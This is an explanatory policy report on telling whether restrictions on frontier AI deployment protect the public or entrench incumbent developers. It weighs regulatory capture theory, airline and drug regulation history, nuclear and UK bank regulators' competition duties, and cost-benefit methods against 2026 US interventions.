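# Judging whether a restriction on frontier AI deployment serves the public or protects incumbents

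## What has to be shown, and why it is disputed

A deployment restriction is a rule, order or agreement that blocks, delays, limits or sets conditions on making an AI model available. This report covers restrictions on frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability at the time. Governments restrict these models because they can help people break into computer networks or build weapons, and because a model may act in ways its developer did not intend. But a restriction also changes who can sell what to whom, so it can protect incumbents, the firms already established in a market when the restriction is introduced. In 2026, critics accused the largest American developers of wanting this protection.

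Restrictions take several forms:

- A government can order a developer to withdraw a model. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5, and Anthropic, which had no way to admit only US citizens, switched the model off worldwide, according to Mondaq, a legal news service.
- Gated access means release to selected customers only. The Trump administration reportedly asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 first to a small group of approved organisations. Anthropic had gated its Mythos model that April by its own choice, which falls outside the definition, since no rule, order or agreement required it.
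- Officials can test a model before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 invites developers to submit advanced models for a federal security review of up to 30 days. The order disclaims any mandatory licensing, though Mondaq questions how voluntary the review is when export controls followed within two weeks.
- Duties can apply above a threshold, a set level of training compute, revenue or capability. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, uses training compute: developers above the line must publish a transparency report when they release a new frontier model. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants a federal law that uses capability instead, under which the authorities could block a model that reaches a given level without matching safeguards, as Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports.
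- Developers can agree among themselves to slow down. So far this is a proposal and an accusation. Six companies signed a White House accord in September 2026 that has them meet regularly on safety standards, and a lawsuit claims that four developers have already agreed to improve their products more slowly, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #83*. Amodei has said such talks would need a narrow waiver from antitrust law.

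Much of this rests on older legal powers or on promises. Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that federal legislation has largely stalled. But Democrats take over both houses of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have called for a bill. Its drafters will hear both that the rules protect the public and that they protect Anthropic and OpenAI. Economists have argued over such claims for decades, and most of what people now say about AI borrows from one of their accounts of why regulation exists.

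### Rival accounts of why regulation exists

On the public-interest account, governments regulate to correct market failures. *General Theories of Regulation* (Den Hertog, 1998) surveys the main ones. One is the externality, a cost that falls on someone outside the transaction, such as a hospital that loses its records to an attacker who used a chatbot. Another is missing information, as when a customer cannot inspect a model for faults that its developer knows about. A third is market power, the ability of a seller with few rivals to charge more or offer less. The first two can justify holding back a dangerous model. Market power usually counts against a restriction, because a rule that reduces the number of competitors gives the remaining ones more of it.

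Competition can make the safety problem worse. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls a commercial race to the bottom on safety "very real", although he thinks careful firms can also raise other firms' standards by example. If a cautious developer loses customers to a less careful rival, a rule that binds both removes that disadvantage. Wheeler, in *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, also argues that the companies' own commitments are not enough to serve the public interest.

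The weakness of this account is that it doesn't explain why a legislature would act when a rule is needed, or why it would pass the useful version of the rule. Peltzman (1976), in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation*, observed that the account comes close to treating regulation as free. A market fails, a demand for regulation somehow arises, and the political process meets that demand at no cost.

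In 1971 Stigler argued the opposite in *The theory of economic regulation*. He claimed that, as a rule, an industry acquires its regulation, and the regulation works mainly for the industry's benefit. Because the state can coerce, it can do things for a firm that no private party can. It can pay subsidies, keep out new rivals, hold down substitutes (butter producers would like to suppress margarine) and enforce common prices. Stigler expected any industry with enough political power to try to control entry to its market. His examples included the Civil Aeronautics Board, which had not admitted any new trunk airline since its creation in 1938.

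Stigler argued that established firms ask the state for barriers to entry rather than money because newcomers would share in the money. His example was the American quotas on imported oil, which cost consumers $5 billion or more a year and which their defenders justified by national defence. He argued that a tariff would have served defence more cheaply because the treasury would have kept the proceeds, whereas the quotas left the gain with existing refiners. The same reasoning can be used to check any restriction. If another instrument would reach the stated goal without enriching established firms, someone should explain why the government did not choose it.

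The industry gets its way because each consumer loses only a little on each policy, and learning enough to oppose it takes more effort than the loss is worth. The firms have a lot at stake, and they can offer a political party the two things it needs, votes and resources. R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited government, applies this argument to AI and adds that the entrepreneurs who have yet to enter the market are the least organised group of all.

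Stigler claimed more than his evidence supported. His best case was the weight limits that American states had put on trucks by the early 1930s, when railroads were losing freight to them. Texas and Louisiana limited a truck to 7,000 pounds of cargo if it served two or more railroad stations, and so competed with the railroad, but allowed 14,000 pounds if it served only one. Across the states, limits were looser where farmers owned more trucks, where rail hauls were longer (trucks were a weaker threat there) and where more roads had good surfaces. Road quality represents the public's interest in its roads, so even in this case the public interest had some influence on the limits. Stigler called all three variables significant, yet in his equation for six-wheeled trucks the t-value for road quality is only 1.15, well below the usual threshold of about 2. His second test, on when states began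 to license eleven occupations, produced results he called "not robust", and more than half the coefficients were not significant.

Posner's *Theories of Economic Regulation* (1974) judged the economists' version of capture theory the most promising one available, but found significant weaknesses in its logic and evidence. ProMarket's *George Stigler 50 Years Later* (2022) finds the evidence of political distortion overwhelming, but rejects the conclusion that regulation is always worse than the problem it addresses. That seems right. Stigler's work gives us reason to examine closely who gains and who loses from a regulation rather than assume the answer.

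Peltzman's own contribution was to put the argument into a model and find that the industry does not get everything. A politician wants the largest possible majority $M$:

$$M = n f - (N - n) h$$

Here $N$ is the number of voters and $n$ the number in the favoured group. The term $f$ is the net probability that a member of that group supports the politician, and $h$ the net probability that somebody outside it opposes him. Enlarging the group brings in more supporters but leaves each with a smaller gain, and so less reason to turn out. Taking more from outsiders raises $h$.

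For a regulated price, Peltzman lets the majority depend on the price $p$, which consumers dislike, and on the producers' profit $\pi$, which producers reward. The politician raises the price until the votes gained through extra profit equal the votes lost among consumers:

$$M_\pi \, \pi_p = -M_p$$

where $\pi_p$ is the extra profit from a slightly higher price, $M_\pi$ the votes that another dollar of profit brings, and $-M_p$ the votes that the higher price costs. As long as consumers punish price rises at all, the right-hand side is positive, so $\pi_p$ must be positive too. Profit is then still climbing when the politician stops, which puts the price below the one a monopolist would choose. The industry does worse than it would in a perfect private cartel, and consumers keep part of the surplus. Peltzman adds that Stigler reached the same conclusion at the same time: agencies will not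 serve a single interest exclusively.

If rules normally split their benefits among different groups, a rule may still favour large AI developers overall even if one clause hurts a large developer. And when a clause helps a large developer, that company may not have written it.

The idea that comes up most often in arguments about AI is from *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), which the economist Bruce Yandle wrote while he was executive director of the Federal Trade Commission. Yandle took his example from laws that restricted the sale of alcohol. Baptists supported them because they thought drink was evil, and bootleggers supported them because closing the legal shops sent customers their way. The two groups did not need to meet or conspire. The Baptists' moral case gave politicians a respectable public reason to support the laws. Looking back in 1999, Yandle wrote that "durable social regulation"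 evolves when both kinds of group demand it (quoted in Rick Reviews Books' *Author Interview*, 2014). Dudley (2018), in *Bootleggers & Baptists*, drew on her service in several administrations and found the pattern in all of them, though the moral arguments changed a good deal depending on who was in power.

In the R Street Institute's AI version, safety advocates are the Baptists and the leading developers are the bootleggers, though it grants that many of the advocates are undoubtedly sincere. One person can also play both roles, since an executive with a lead to defend can sincerely believe his own warnings and still profit if governments act on them. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopoly, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the views on AI safety are "very genuinely held", but that companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic are vulnerable to cheaper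 competitors. The article, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, also cites a Mozilla estimate that openly downloadable models trail the leading closed American ones by only a little over four months.

### Three separate questions

Public argument about these rules tends to treat three separate questions as one. Does the rule's benefit to the public outweigh the higher prices, lost uses and slower progress it causes? Does it create incumbent advantage, a gain in market position for established firms over rivals or entrants? And did the incumbents bring the rule about? Only the last question concerns regulatory capture, in which an industry uses its influence to turn regulation away from the public interest and towards its own.

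Public benefit, incumbent advantage and incumbent influence each require different evidence. Public benefit depends on how much harm the model could do and how much of that harm the rule prevents. Evidence of incumbent advantage comes from compliance costs, market entry and market shares. Showing that incumbents influenced the rule requires tracing its history, and how much proof is needed is a separate question.

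The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* shows how easily questions of motive, competitive advantage and safety are confused. It asks "Cui bono?" (who benefits?), allows that Amodei may have some benevolent intentions, and argues that his proposals would burden newcomers far more than deep-pocketed firms. If that is correct, it establishes an incumbent advantage but leaves open whether outside evaluators inside the laboratories catch dangerous models before release. R Street Institute explicitly sets that question aside when it writes that safety legislation creates openings for capture "regardless of the actual magnitude of these risks". Amodei's defence that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission is testimony about motive, and does not address the problem of a start-up that cannot afford the audit.

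A restriction can benefit the public, give incumbents an advantage, do both, or do neither. The table places an older rule in each of these four categories. The placements are illustrative, and each depends on the condition given with it.

| | Established firms gain an advantage | Established firms gain no advantage |
|---|---|---|
| **The public benefits** | State weight limits on trucks, if the saving in road damage outweighed dearer freight; railroads gained either way | A special tax on whiskey, if it reduces harmful drinking; every distiller pays, old or new |
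| **The public does not benefit** | Oil import quotas, if a tariff would have served defence for less; existing refiners kept the gain | Car safety standards, if they left the death rate unchanged and cost every maker the same |

The truck limits, the oil quotas and the whiskey tax come from Stigler, who listed the tax among the exceptional rules that plainly hurt the industry they fall on. The entry for the car standards relies on a 1975 study by Peltzman that found no effect on highway deaths and is quoted in the Fraser Institute's *Regulation* (2023). Other researchers have contested that finding, and if they are right, the standards belong one row higher. The whiskey entry can also be disputed, because brewers gain when the state taxes a substitute for beer. Whether the tax helps or hurts incumbents therefore depends on which firms and which market are being considered. Similarly, an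 AI rule that costs all the closed-model companies equally may still favour them as a group over developers who release their models openly.

A single kind of AI restriction can land in any of the four cells. For example, a compulsory test before release benefits the public without favoring any firm if it catches dangerous models and costs little. If only the largest developers can afford the test, incumbents gain too, though the public may still come out ahead if the danger is grave enough. A test that misses the danger is a waste if it is cheap, and a barrier to entry presented as a safety measure if it is expensive. These outcomes don't depend on why anybody proposed the test.

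The motives of a restriction's supporters therefore do not establish whether it benefits the public or whether it gives incumbents an advantage. Closing the shops may reduce drunkenness however greedy the bootlegger is, and a sincere Baptist can campaign for a law that does not reduce it. Motives do affect how far we should trust the evidence supporters provide. Regulators depend on developers for much of what they know about frontier models, so when a company that stands to gain from a rule also supplies the evidence for it, someone without that stake should check the evidence. If it holds up, the company's interest is no reason to reject it.

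The report begins with the methods of economic and safety regulators, because the two start from different presumptions about restrictions. The first tests cover the harm and how it compares with the drawbacks of restriction, how well the measure fits the harm, how it affects competition and who influenced it. Agreements among developers come next, because competition law treats restraint agreed among rivals differently from restraint ordered by a government. The last test is procedure, and the American interventions of summer 2026 serve as the case for applying all the tests.

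## How economic regulators and safety regulators approach the question

Economic regulation controls prices, entry or terms of service, usually on the grounds that competition has failed or would fail. Safety regulation controls products or conduct to prevent physical or social harm, regardless of competition. Either kind of regulator can refuse a firm permission to sell, and the two refusals look similar from outside. An economic regulator refuses because it thinks the market doesn't need another seller, while a safety regulator refuses because the product might hurt someone. Almost everyone who wants to restrict frontier AI argues on safety grounds. Their critics suspect that the result will resemble economic regulation, which makes the history of economic regulation relevant.

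### Permission to compete

The main American tool for controlling entry was the certificate of public convenience and necessity, a licence that a firm needed before it could offer a service. The common law had no such requirement, and a carrier could enter a trade simply by offering its services to the public. *Certificates of Convenience and Necessity* (1929) traces the requirement to state statutes, beginning with New York's for railroads in 1892 and for street railways in 1895. In 1915 the Washington State Legislature required a certificate from any new utility whose service was similar in character and location to an existing one, so the requirement applied to the newcomers that would have competed with incumbents.

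There was a respectable reason to limit entry. Two sets of water mains under one street cost far more than one, and a railroad that loses its busy routes to a rival may abandon its quiet ones. The problem was the burden of proof. The applicant had to show that the public needed its service before it had customers for that service. Existing firms could argue at the hearing that they already met the need, and they knew far more about the traffic and the costs.

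*CON Job*, published by the libertarian Cato Institute, describes a Missouri mover named Munie who had to prove a "public need" for his business. The statute did not define the phrase, and a decision could take six months to a year. He withdrew his application and applied instead to work in part of St. Louis. His competitors didn't object, and he got the licence. If the movers had divided the territory by private agreement, they would have had an antitrust problem.

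In 1932 the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that required ice sellers to obtain a certificate of necessity. Justice Sutherland wrote that the law's practical tendency was to "shut out new enterprises". The case concerned ice, and six years later Congress set up a certificate system for airlines. The Capital Research Center, which quotes Sutherland's opinion, therefore goes too far when it claims that the decision outlawed certificates of necessity.

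### The Civil Aeronautics Board

In the 1930s, United was the only airline serving San Francisco, and TWA wanted to open a branch route there from Albuquerque. According to Time's *Transport Frozen Carriers*, the federal commission in charge admitted that the route was in the public interest but refused it because the law seemed to forbid new service that competed with an established one.

The agency that became the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB) took over regulation of entry and fares in 1938. Airlines that were already flying could claim a "grandfather" certificate, although the Civil Aeronautics Authority's *Civil Aeronautics Journal* (1940) records that one small carrier, Condor Air Lines, failed to get one. Everybody else had to go through a hearing. A judge's opinion in one case, *United Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Board* (Prettyman, 1946), shows how long that could take. In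 1943 officials proposed a route from Denver to Los Angeles via Las Vegas, and four airlines applied. An examiner heard the applications together, took extensive testimony and recommended United. The Board then made its own decision, United challenged it in court, and the parties were still arguing about the route in 1946.

The existing carriers' finances mattered in these cases. In the Second Circuit's *E. Air Lines, Inc. v. Civil Aeronautics Bd* (1959), the third airline between Chicago and Miami received its certificate based on a finding that the market could support three "on an economic basis". Existing airlines could still sue after a newcomer won a certificate. In *American Airlines, Inc* (1965), Judge Burger considered a challenge by American and other airlines to certificates that allowed two charter companies to carry passengers across the Atlantic.

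As the first section noted, Stigler found that the Board had let in no new trunk airline (one of the large national carriers) since 1938. The Board did certify some smaller airlines, such as Air New England. Kaplan and Graham, who were economists on the Board's own staff, reported in *Airline Deregulation Is Working* that it often awarded routes without trying to find out which carrier could serve them most cheaply. GAO (1981), the auditing agency of the US Congress, judged that the Board had "scrupulously protected airlines from competition".

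The best evidence on fares comes from California, because airlines that flew only within the state were outside the Board's jurisdiction. Jordan (1975), in *CAB Regulation and Airline Efficiency*, estimated that regulation raised fares by as much as 50 to 100 percent. He also showed that much of the extra money covered emptier planes and lower output per employee. Between 1954 and 1965 the California carriers filled about 71 percent of their seats, while the trunk airlines filled 59 percent of theirs in coach. In 1965 Pacific Southwest Airlines, the largest of the California carriers, produced 804,000 passenger-miles per employee against a trunk average of 333,000. Part of that gap arose because the trunks carried more cargo and offered first class, but after allowing for this Jordan still put Pacific Southwest's output per employee at about double theirs. In reply to the objection that California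 had unusually busy routes, he said he had compared schedules on those same routes and found that the California airlines matched their flights more closely to demand.

Despite high fares and fast-growing demand, the protected airlines did not earn consistently high profits. The Board controlled fares but had little control over service, so airlines competed by offering more flights, newer aircraft and better meals. As a result, they flew emptier planes and retired them earlier. Unions could press for higher wages without worrying that a cheaper airline would enter and take the jobs, and aircraft makers sold more planes. Looking only at incumbents' profits could therefore miss a clear case of incumbent advantage.

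It's harder to say how much deregulation itself lowered fares. GAO's *Airline Deregulation* (1990) found that real fares per mile were about 5 percent lower in 1988 than in 1979 at airports serving large communities, and over 9 percent lower at those serving smaller communities. GAO also found that from 1980 to 2005 the median fare fell almost 40 percent in real terms, though less on short and little-travelled routes, and the average number of competitors in a market rose from 2.2 to 3.5.

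But fares were already falling before 1978. The Los Angeles Times (1990) reported on a study that found ticket prices dropped about 30 percent between 1967 and 1978, while fuel prices rose about 50 percent. Fuel then got about 25 percent cheaper in the decade after deregulation. A simple before-and-after comparison attributes the effects of both the earlier decline and the cheaper fuel to deregulation. Jordan's comparison is better evidence that the Board kept fares high than the trend after 1978, because his two groups of airlines flew in the same years and bought the same fuel.

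### Approval before sale

The usual method in safety regulation is premarket approval, which bars the sale of a product until its maker has shown that it meets a standard. An American company with a new drug first tests it in the laboratory and on animals. It then asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to test it on people, usually in three phases: small trials to find a tolerable dose, larger ones to look for an effect, and trials with hundreds or thousands of patients to confirm the effect and catch side effects. The FDA then decides whether the drug works and whether its benefits justify its risks. If the evidence is weak, the FDA rejects the drug and does not have to prove that it is dangerous.

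Amodei writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that new drugs typically take seven to eight years to get through the regulatory system at the FDA or its European counterpart. He attributes part of the delay to an assumption that new drugs often don't work and often have serious safety problems even when they do.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves aircraft in stages. To get a type certificate, which covers the design, a manufacturer has to show by analysis, ground tests and flight tests that the design meets the airworthiness standards for that class of aircraft. The factory needs a production certificate, and each finished aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate. Competitors cannot oppose any of these approvals on the ground that the market already has enough aircraft.

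Premarket approval denies incumbents the opening they used at the Civil Aeronautics Board (CAB), because reviewers consider competition little or not at all. For example, Congress created a shorter approval route for generic drugs partly to lower prices, but the FDA reviewer still decides each application on scientific grounds.

An approval file contains evidence about one drug, but not about drugs that small companies abandoned because they could not pay for the last round of trials, or about the price patients pay when only one company finishes its trials. An approval that costs $100 million adds $1 to the cost of each unit for a firm that sells 100 million units, and $100 for a firm that sells one million. The agency's staff do not intend to favour the larger firm, but none of them is responsible for noticing when this happens. Researchers have measured how drug regulation affects small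 firms, and their findings belong with the competition test.

Some of a safety regulator's mistakes are also more visible than others. If it approves a drug that kills people, the victims can be identified, and lawsuits and hearings follow. People who die while a good drug waits for approval rarely know that it would have saved them. An official who wants to keep the job will therefore lean towards delay, even without pressure from industry.

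| | Economic regulation of entry | Safety approval before sale |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A firm wants to enter a market or add a service | A firm wants to sell a new product |
| Burden of proof | The applicant must show that the public needs the service, and existing firms may argue that it doesn't | The applicant must show that the product meets a safety standard |
| Evidence | Traffic forecasts, costs, the finances of existing firms | Clinical trials, engineering analysis, flight tests |
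| Remedy | Refuse entry, limit it to certain routes or customers, set the price | Refuse approval, demand changes, limit the use, withdraw the product |
| Typical error | Keeping out a firm that would have served customers better or more cheaply | Approving a harmful product, or (harder to see) holding back a good one |

### What aviation kept in 1978

Until 1978, American airlines were subject to both economic and safety regulation. GAO's *Deregulation* explains that Congress ended the Civil Aeronautics Board's control because it worried that regulation made airlines inefficient and many fares too high. The *Airline Deregulation Act of 1978* aimed to create a system that "relies on competitive market forces" for the quality, variety and price of air services.

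According to Kansas State University's *Major Provisions of the Airline Deregulation Act*, the Act required the CAB to issue certificates to any applicant that was "fit, willing, and able", and the applicant no longer had to show a public need. Each airline could also add one route a year without asking the Board. The Board closed at the start of 1985, but the same standard still applies to domestic applicants. For international services, the statute still requires "public convenience and necessity", but it presumes that a service meets this test, and anybody who opposes the service has to prove otherwise. The FAA continued to certify aircraft throughout.

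Airline deregulation is good evidence that a government can regulate safety without controlling entry and fares. The government did not need to limit the number of airlines in order to inspect their aircraft. GAO later judged that bringing back control of entry and fares would probably undo much of what consumers had gained. Similarly, someone who wants mandatory testing of AI does not have to defend a limit on the number of developers. If a safety proposal does contain such a limit, the limit needs its own justification.

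The growth in the number of airlines after 1978 does not show that safety certification has no effect on competition. The newcomers of the 1980s could buy or lease aircraft that were already certified, because the manufacturer pays for the type certificate. A frontier developer is much more like the manufacturer, since it builds the thing that has to pass the test. A start-up that builds its product on another company's approved model would be in the airline's position. The growth in airlines is therefore some evidence about start-ups of that kind, but very little about new rivals to OpenAI or Anthropic.

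Incumbent airlines also kept advantages unrelated to certificates. GAO's *Airline Deregulation* found that at four airports where the government rations take-off and landing slots, established airlines had increased their holdings since 1978, while newer airlines' share stayed low. Fares at ten airports with slot limits or similar constraints were consistently higher than at comparable airports. These fare figures don't show whether freer entry made flying more or less dangerous. Measuring that would require accident records.

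### Regulators with both duties

One remedy for safety agencies that ignore competition is to require them by law to consider it, as the United States did with nuclear power. Under Section 105 of the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, before granting a reactor licence, the agency had to find whether the licensed activity would "create or maintain a situation inconsistent with" the antitrust laws. It could hold a hearing on the question and attach conditions to the licence. The worry was that a large utility that owned both the new reactor and the transmission lines could squeeze the small municipal utilities around it.

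The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the courts gradually narrowed this duty. In *American Pub. Power Ass'n v. NRC* (1993), the D.C. Circuit rejected an argument by an association of publicly owned utilities that reactors needed a new antitrust review when their licences were renewed. The court relied partly on a congressional report that exempted applications to "review" a licence, which it read as a misprint for "renew". In 1999 the commission stopped conducting antitrust reviews of operating licence transfers. Congress abolished antitrust review for all future applications in 2005.

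The official reason for eliminating antitrust reviews was duplication. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Price-Anderson Act Financial Protection Regulations and Elimination of Antitrust Reviews* (2005) says that agencies more specialised in financial matters could now deal with anticompetitive behaviour by nuclear producers, and mentions that some antitrust hearings had been lengthy. Carolina Power & Light, a utility of the kind the reviews were meant to restrain, was among the commenters who had called them obsolete (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, 1997). The company had an interest in saying so, but it also had a point, because federal rules had by then opened the transmission lines to other producers. The conditions on existing licences stayed in force.

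Repealing the nuclear review was sensible if another agency really was watching for harm to competition. That condition is worth checking before anyone copies the repeal for AI, because a competition authority normally looks at what firms do, such as merging or fixing prices, and a safety rule that drives out small developers involves no such conduct. The nuclear review at least required someone to consider competition before the licence was granted.

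Britain gives its financial regulators a standing duty to consider competition, ranked below safety. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) is the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks and insurers. Its two primary objectives are to promote the safety and soundness of those firms and to protect insurance policyholders. Dickinson, Humphry and colleagues (2015), in *The Prudential Regulation Authority's secondary competition objective*, explain that the PRA at first only had to "have regard" to the need to minimise harm to competition. A parliamentary commission wanted competition to carry more weight, and in March 2014 the PRA gained a secondary objective to facilitate effective competition. Another secondary objective, on growth and international competitiveness, followed in 2023. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority's *Our secondary objectives*, the PRA is legally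 required to advance its secondary objectives "so far as reasonably possible" when it advances its primary ones.

What happens when the two aims conflict depends on what "secondary" means. On the strictest reading, the PRA would always choose the safest rule available and consider competition only to break a tie. Ties are rare, so the secondary objective would hardly ever matter. The PRA reads it more generously. According to the Prudential Regulation Authority (2025), it may even lower a standard for the sake of a secondary objective, provided that the result is still an appropriate level of safety. If $S(r)$ is the safety that a rule $r$ delivers, $C(r)$ its effect on competition and $\bar{S}$ the level of safety the PRA considers appropriate, this comes close to

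$$\max_r \; C(r) \quad \text{subject to} \quad S(r) \ge \bar{S}$$

The UK's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) keeps some discretion when choosing between rules that meet the safety floor $\bar{S}$. Suppose two capital rules both meet it, but one is a little safer and the other makes it easier to open a new bank. Dickinson and colleagues write that the PRA should consider the second rule but is "not necessarily required to adopt" it. The PRA must reject any rule that falls below the floor, however much it would help competition.

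That has had some effect. Every formal policy paper inside the PRA must include an analysis of competition. The PRA now has a unit that helps new banks through authorisation and a simpler set of rules for small banks. It has also narrowed the gap between the capital requirements small banks face under standard formulas and those large banks calculate with their own models.

One weakness of this design is that the secondary objectives apply when the PRA makes rules or general policy, but not when it makes decisions about a single firm. An AI agency built the same way would have to consider competition when it set a testing threshold, but not when it ordered a particular company to withdraw a particular model. Last summer's most disputed interventions were directed at individual companies in this way.

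The other weakness is that a rule can promote competitiveness while reducing competition, or the reverse. A government that wants its AI industry to beat China's may decide that three strong national developers are better than thirty weak ones. The British formula gives these two secondary objectives equal standing, so it provides no basis for choosing between them when they conflict.

The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) also insists that its primary and secondary objectives complement each other and involve no trade-off. That is often true, because a banking crisis is bad for growth. But officials who start from that view have less reason to look for cases where it fails, and Dickinson and colleagues accepted that such cases might exist. It is also not known how much the growth objective has achieved. The PRA reports that the Bank's internal evaluators found it gaining traction among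 staff, but that is a finding about process rather than results. Bailey said his speech *The role of research in Prudential Regulation* offered no definitive answers on how financial regulation affects growth.

### What AI proposals borrow

Bank regulators can estimate both the costs and the benefits of a rule. The Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* describes how the Bank committee that sets the benchmark for bank capital, currently about 13 percent of risk-weighted assets, weighs more expensive borrowing against fewer and milder crises. The estimates are rough. In the studies that the Prudential Regulation Authority cites, the median estimate of a banking crisis's cumulative cost is 19 percent of a year's output if the damage is temporary and 158 percent if some of it is permanent. But regulators have many past banking crises to study, and nobody has a comparable series of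 AI disasters. The regulatory approaches borrowed from other industries differ in how much this lack of a record matters.

Amodei takes aviation as his model and wants frontier models to pass technical tests before release. Under the executive order of 2 June 2026, officials also review models before release, as in premarket approval, but developers can legally decline the review. Both approaches depend on having a test that gives meaningful results. An aircraft engineer can calculate the load at which a wing should fail, then check the result by bending the wing until it breaks. Amodei writes that Anthropic asked only for transparency in 2023 and 2024 because it was unclear how best to test for AI's risks. He now says that the risks are clearly here, which may be true, but that doesn't mean anyone can measure them well enough to pass or fail a model. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*,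 which summarises the company's proposal, still calls on governments and industry to develop a body of qualified evaluators and set standards for them.

No restriction described so far makes a developer prove that the public needs another model, which was the core of the utility test. Gated access comes closest. When officials decide which organisations may use GPT-5.6 first, they control the terms of service, as the CAB did, even though their reason is safety. Officials need to measure the model less but know more about the customers, because they have to judge who would use it safely and who can wait without serious harm. An excluded company has a commercial grievance whatever the reason, particularly if its competitor has access.

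The requests for an antitrust waiver and the lawsuit against four developers fall under competition law. Its default rule is that rivals should not agree to hold back, and those who want an exception have to justify it. A court can usually judge an agreement by prices and output. To judge an agreement to slow down, it would also need to know how much danger the delay avoided, which would depend on the same uncertain tests.

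While the tests are this uncertain, a lot depends on whether an inconclusive result blocks a model or allows its release. Amodei gives both answers in the same essay. He first says that the government should block models that do not meet high safety standards, which is the rule for aircraft and would block a model whose results were unclear. A few lines later, in his list of proposals, he says the government may block a model if it is found to present unacceptable risks, which would allow the release of a model with the same unclear results.

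## Establish the harm and weigh it against the cost of restriction

A government that blocks a model because a test was inconclusive still has to say what harm it fears, rather than just cite "advanced cyber capability." It might say that, within a year, criminals who can't program would use the model to break into several hundred hospitals and lock their records. Outsiders can check this claim because it specifies the attackers, the targets and a time frame.

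The case for restriction also depends on who would be harmed. Customers who would harm only themselves can choose not to buy a model, and a warning may be all they need. The case for state action is much stronger when the people harmed have no such choice, as with hospital patients.

Then the regulator has to explain why liability would not be enough. A developer that had to pay for all the damage its model caused would hold back a dangerous model without being ordered to. But an attacker who uses the model may be abroad, the victim may never learn which model was used, and a court may blame the attacker alone. Damages are also limited to what the company can pay. A developer with $50 billion to lose bears at most a tenth of a $500 billion catastrophe, so it may take risks it would refuse if it bore the whole loss. For ordinary harms, such as bad tax advice, these problems are smaller and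 lawsuits may be enough.

Developers have other reasons to be careful. A company that sells to banks would lose customers if criminals used its model to rob one, and Anthropic restricted access to Mythos without being ordered to. But the race to the bottom that Amodei describes pushes developers to be less careful. The regulator has to estimate what the developer would have done without the restriction and count only the harm the restriction prevents beyond that. If the company's own filters already stop 90% of dangerous requests, the regulator can credit the restriction with stopping at most the remaining 10%.

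### Marginal risk and substitutes

Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond that of tools already available. An attacker who loses access to one model can turn to a search engine, an older model, a rival's product or an open-weight model, whose developer publishes the trained parameters. Anyone with enough hardware can run an open-weight model and remove its safeguards. A model can therefore be very good at a dangerous task and still add little risk if an open-weight model is nearly as good at it.

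Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI capabilities, estimated in October 2025 that open models lagged by about three months on average. Mozilla's figure is similar, at a little over four months, although Mozilla promotes open models and so has some reason to find a short lag. Both figures describe general ability, and the lag in hacking or virology could be longer or shorter. A regulator worried about one of those fields needs an estimate specific to it.

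If a four-month lag did hold for the dangerous skill, blocking one closed model for a year would provide about four months of protection. For the other eight months, people would go without the model and get very little protection in return. The first four months could still be worthwhile if software companies used them to fix the flaws that the model can find.

Ten developers with similar models can each truthfully argue that blocking theirs alone would change little, because attackers could use a substitute. If the regulator accepts this argument from all ten, it restricts nobody, so it should also estimate what a rule covering all ten would achieve. That rule would leave attackers fewer alternatives, but it would also delay a larger number of useful products and may harm competition more.

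### How American and European officials do the weighing

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which reviews major regulations for the president, sets out the method in Circular A-4. The version in force dates from 2003. OMB replaced it in November 2023, but Executive Order 14192 directed OMB to reinstate it, and OMB did so on 12 February 2025. The White House list of OMB memoranda, which runs to late June 2026, shows no later change. In *Revision of Circular A-4 Is Warranted to Reflect the Advances in Scholarship*, Cordes (2026) supports revising the circular, with some caveats, and draws on comments he wrote as one of eight peer reviewers of the 2023 draft.

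The version matters partly because of the discount rate, which converts a future loss into a present one. A loss of $H$ that arrives in $n$ years counts today as

$$\frac{H}{(1+r)^n}$$

The 2003 circular uses discount rates of 3 and 7 percent, while the 2023 version used 2 percent. A $500 billion disaster ten years away counts as $372 billion at 3 percent and $254 billion at 7 percent. For an attack that officials expect within months, the choice of rate makes almost no difference.

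A full analysis is required only for large rules. According to *Regulatory Impact Analysis*, a set of answers on the Department of Transportation's website, a rule qualifies if its benefits, costs or transfers reach $100 million in any one year, or if it materially harms, among other things, competition or public safety. The 2003 circular added formal probability analysis for rules with an impact above $1 billion, and OMB may return a rule to the agency if the analysis is inadequate. These requirements apply to general rules and not to an order directed at a single company, though officials can still do the same analysis before issuing one.

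The European Union gives its officials more choice of method. The European Commission's *'Better regulation' toolbox* (2025) describes cost-benefit analysis, which converts every effect into money, and multi-criteria analysis, which leaves each effect in its own units (euros, tonnes of emissions, a grade from very bad to very good) and ranks the options by weighting those effects. Most of the Commission's assessments mix the two. Multi-criteria analysis avoids pricing every effect, but the weights can decide the result, so an official can choose weights that favour the option they already want. The Commission asks officials to start with equal weights, justify any others, and test whether changing the weights changes the ranking.

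The toolbox illustrates uncertainty with an estimate of what an accident at a proposed chemical plant would cost. Analysts give each uncertain input, such as the number of people nearby or the medical cost per person, a range of values with probabilities, then run the model a few thousand times with values drawn from those ranges. The cost comes out between €2 billion and €20 billion with 95 percent confidence, and the stock of flammable material accounts for 38 percent of the variance. So an official who wants a better estimate should start by finding out how much flammable material the plant will hold.

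An AI regulator could copy the procedure, but the inputs would be far less reliable. Engineers have data on fires and explosions, but nobody has comparable data on how many people would try to misuse a new model. If the inputs are guesses, running the calculation thousands of times doesn't make the results more reliable. The Commission itself warns against "quantification at all costs".

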